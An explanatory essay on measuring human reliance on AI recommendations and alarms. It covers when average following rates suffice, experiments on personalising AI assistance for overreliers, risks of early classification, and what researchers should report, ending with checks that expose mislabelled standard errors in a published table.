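Giving the agent more freedom isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, using an AI model to rate how well users understood their task. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and five from novices. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A model also judged success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert when their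 sessions went smoothly.

A developer who approves every action might also be checking the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers know little about whether people who review an agent's code carefully also look closely at its actions. This matters because a harmful action may leave no trace in the code. If a developer approves a command that deletes customer records, the customers are harmed, but a later code review may find nothing wrong. A company that knew only that its staff approved 97% of requests could not tell which developers would have stopped that command.

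## When the average is enough, and what to report beside it

Some questions can be answered correctly with an average, even if it describes no individual operator. A manager often needs only the average to estimate how many mistakes a large workforce will make, or to decide which of two alarm designs to install everywhere.

### Questions an average can answer

When operators cannot check an alarm, their mean following rate is enough to predict their total errors. If 100 operators each receive ten alarms with a PPV of 0.70 and act on 70% of them on average, a manager can expect about 420 errors in the 1,000 alarms, whether the group resembles population A or B.

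If operators can check alarms, the overall following rate is no longer enough, but two averages are. With *t* again standing for the share of true alarms an operator acts on and *f* for the share of false ones,

expected errors per alarm = PPV × (1 − mean *t*) + (1 − PPV) × mean *f*

The students in Dixon and colleagues' study agreed with 93% of 40 true alarms and 35% of 32 false ones, so they averaged about 14 errors in 72 alarms. That average would be the same for any mix of strategies that produced those rates.

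This calculation still works if a miss is more serious than a false alarm, since the manager can weight each count by the seriousness of that type of error. But all misses must be equally serious, and the averages must give more weight to operators who receive more alarms.

Averages also work for comparing two designs in a randomised trial. The trial usually observes each person's errors with only one design, but the difference between the two groups' means still estimates the average effect on everyone, however much the effect varies from person to person. If all operators must have the same design and the manager wants the fewest errors, that average is the right basis for the choice. The trial has to compare errors rather than following rates, because a higher following rate can mean better or worse decisions.

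### Where the average falls short

Rare, severe errors break the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, operators make 20 minor errors with the first design, and ten minor errors and one disastrous error with the second. The second design has the lower error rate, 1.1% compared with 2%. But if the disaster does as much harm as 100 minor errors, the second design does as much harm as 110 minor errors, compared with 20 for the first. A trial could easily miss this, because at an average rate of one disaster per 1,000 decisions, a trial of that length has a 37% chance of containing none.

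The harm from errors can also depend on who makes them. If a gas leak causes an explosion only when one operator ignores several alarms in a row, the same number of misses is far more dangerous when concentrated in a few people than when spread evenly, as in the earlier night shift example.

The average is also not enough when people depend on a single operator. If ten sites each have one operator from population B, in which 30% never comply, about three sites will have an operator who never responds to an alarm. Rotating the operators would spread the missed alarms evenly across sites but would not reduce their number. Putting two randomly chosen operators at each site, either of whom can respond, would cut the share of unprotected sites to 9%.

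### An intervention with no average effect

The average effect of a new design is less useful if a manager can give the design to only some operators. Suppose five operators follow every alarm and five follow none, again with a PPV of 0.70 and no way to check whether an alarm is correct. A new display shows them that 70% of alarms are correct. The followers learn that alarms are sometimes wrong and start ignoring a random fifth of them, while the others learn that alarms are usually right and start following a random fifth.

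| | Following rate before | Following rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five who always followed | 100% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Five who never followed | 0% | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a trial reported only the averages, readers would conclude that the display did nothing. That conclusion would be fair if everyone had to have the same display. But showing it only to the five who ignored the alarm would raise the group's accuracy to 54%. The gains and losses here cancel out across people, rather than across cases as they did for the radiologists.

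In this example, the spread of following rates would reveal the effect, because their standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.30. But if the display turned one follower into a non-follower and one non-follower into a follower, the whole distribution would stay the same. To detect that change, researchers have to measure the same people with and without the display. Six of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed found no explicit effect of an intervention on appropriate reliance. Some of those interventions may have had no effect, but an average can't rule out opposite effects on different people.

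### Adapting the aid to the operator

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI should help people differently depending on how readily they accept bad advice. In the main experiment, 526 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens. The best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer scored 0.5. The AI's recommendations averaged about 0.70.

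Early on, each person solved two easy "probe" puzzles for which the AI deliberately recommended a wrong answer. The researchers used the responses to classify people as overreliers or not. The policy for overreliers hid the AI's advice whenever the AI was uncertain. The policy for the others nearly always showed the advice immediately, but asked for their own answer first if the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain. The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI, with the average seconds per puzzle in brackets.

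| Policy after the probes | Everyone | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's group | +0.04 (42) | +0.03 (33) | +0.05 (51) |
| Swapped between the groups | +0.03 (39) | −0.03 (38) | +0.08 (40) |
| Advice always shown first | +0.04 (38) | −0.03 (31) | +0.09 (44) |
| Random mix | 0.00 (44) | −0.10 (39) | +0.09 (49) |

Matching made no difference to the overall score compared with always showing the advice first, but it raised the overreliers' score by 0.06 and lowered the others' by 0.04. The drop was not statistically significant, but the gap between the two effects is about three times its standard error, so the groups probably responded differently. Matching also significantly slowed the others, who took 51 seconds per puzzle instead of 44.

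The table is still weak evidence for personalisation. Under the swapped policy, the others received the overreliers' design, and they were much faster with it than with their own and no less accurate. Judging by these figures, giving everyone that design would have produced an average score of about +0.06 at 36 seconds per puzzle, better than matching on both measures. However, the design had an unrealistic advantage because the experiment treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, whereas real AI systems are sometimes confident and wrong.

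Two further trials suggest that adapting to the case matters more than adapting to the person. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from 142 people to learn policies for when an AI should give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request or nothing. The policies could account for a person's need for cognition. In trials where 316 and 964 people chose exercise plans for fictional characters, the policies designed for accuracy beat always giving a recommendation with an explanation.

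Harvard's engineering school presents this as evidence for AI that adjusts to individual users. But the best policy for accuracy was much the same for people with high and low need for cognition. It was to show the AI's advice when it was right and hide it when it was wrong. When the researchers randomly reassigned people to the two groups 1,000 times, the groups' best accuracy policies differed more than the real groups' did about 10% of the time. The best policies for helping people learn the task did differ between the groups (p = 0.002). But people learned significantly more under the learning policies than under the accuracy policies only in the smaller trial, and only if they had low need for cognition.

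### Classifying people too early

Any system that adapts to a person's early behaviour may put that person in the wrong group. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's overreliance rates were stable throughout a session, which offers some reassurance. Swaroop and colleagues also report that two probes identified overreliers with 92% accuracy in an earlier experiment with 147 people. But they defined overreliers by behaviour in the first half of the session, which included the probes, so responses to the probes helped determine the classification they were used to predict.

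A person's responses to two wrong recommendations are normally limited evidence of how often they accept them. If half of people accept 80% of wrong recommendations and the other half accept 20%, two responses will place only 80% of people in the correct group.

People can also change after the system has classified them, partly because of how it then treats them. In the main experiment, people classified as not overrelying later accepted 41% of wrong recommendations under the policy chosen for them, compared with 18% under the random mix. Swaroop and colleagues think the random mix taught people to check the AI's advice, while the early switch left some people checking the advice, some ignoring it and some accepting all of it.

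Srinivasan and Thomason object to adaptive systems that assume a person's reliance will stay the same, because people's trust in an aid changes as they use it. Their own system gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Their system avoids fixed labels but still depends on frequent trust ratings.

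Probes have drawbacks too. They require the AI to give wrong advice on purpose, and in the main experiment, answering two of them took people about six minutes of a 20-minute session. A hospital would need fake patients, whom doctors might recognise as fake. Adaptive help can also change how people work. Participants' accounts in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of an AI that offers help unprompted, suggest that some users may start to wait for help instead of acting. Participants also disagreed about how much control they wanted over when the help appeared.

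### What to report

Readers can judge whether an average is enough for their purpose if researchers publish the following alongside it:

- A plot of every operator's following rate. It shows whether people cluster near the mean or at the extremes. Swaroop and colleagues noticed the split in strategies under the matched policy by plotting how often people accepted wrong advice.
- Following rates for right and wrong recommendations. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on any single acceptance rate as the correct one, so they often define over- and under-reliance by whether the AI was right.
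- Cross-checking, counted separately from blind following and blind rejection. Otherwise an operator who checks everything can look like one who guesses.
- The number of recommendations each person received, and how many were wrong. All of Schuler's students completed 100 trials, but those with the least reliable alarm received 44 alarms and those with the most reliable received 60. That is only 11 to 15 per quarter, and Schuler warns that using too few trials can make ordinary behaviour look extreme.
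- The standard deviation as well as the standard error. The standard error describes how precisely a study has measured the mean, and it shrinks as more people take part, even if they differ as much as ever.
- Each person's behaviour over time. Researchers can divide the session into blocks or, as Schuler suggests, use a smoothed average.
- Trial-level data, with an anonymous code for each operator. Other researchers can then test for strategies that the original study did not consider. Data from professionals need extra care, because an employer might recognise its staff from their cases.

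Splitting results by whether the AI was right can change how a study looks, but the split also needs careful reading. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested help based on an AI's top two answers and analysed 122 questions on which confidence was low. The help raised people's accuracy by about 10 points overall. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong.

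The paper interprets this asymmetry as overreliance. But when the AI is wrong, overreliance should make people less accurate than they would be alone, and these people did slightly better. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance (p of about 0.11, inferred from the reported p-values).

### Checking a standard error

Schuler's main table of response rates has the heading "Mean (SE)", for standard error, but the values in brackets are standard deviations. Readers can catch this kind of mistake without the original data. Each group has 25 people, and the standard deviation of 25 rates between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.51. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by 5, the square root of the group size, so it cannot exceed about 0.10, yet many of the values in brackets are above 0.4.

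Labeling a value as a standard deviation or a standard error changes what a reader would conclude. If the final value of 0.42 for the group with a PPV of 0.57 were a standard error, the experiment would have given almost no information about that group's mean blind compliance. As a standard deviation, it means that the students differed greatly, but it implies a standard error of 0.08, so the experiment measured their mean fairly well.

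The same kind of check reveals another mistake. In the third quarter, students whose alarm had a PPV of 0.46 relied blindly on 27% of silences, with 0.48 reported in brackets. With a mean of 0.27, even the standard deviation cannot be more than about 0.45. These students checked nearly all the other silences, and the standard deviation for checking was 0.39, so the correct value is probably close to 0.39. Only the trial-level data could confirm this.
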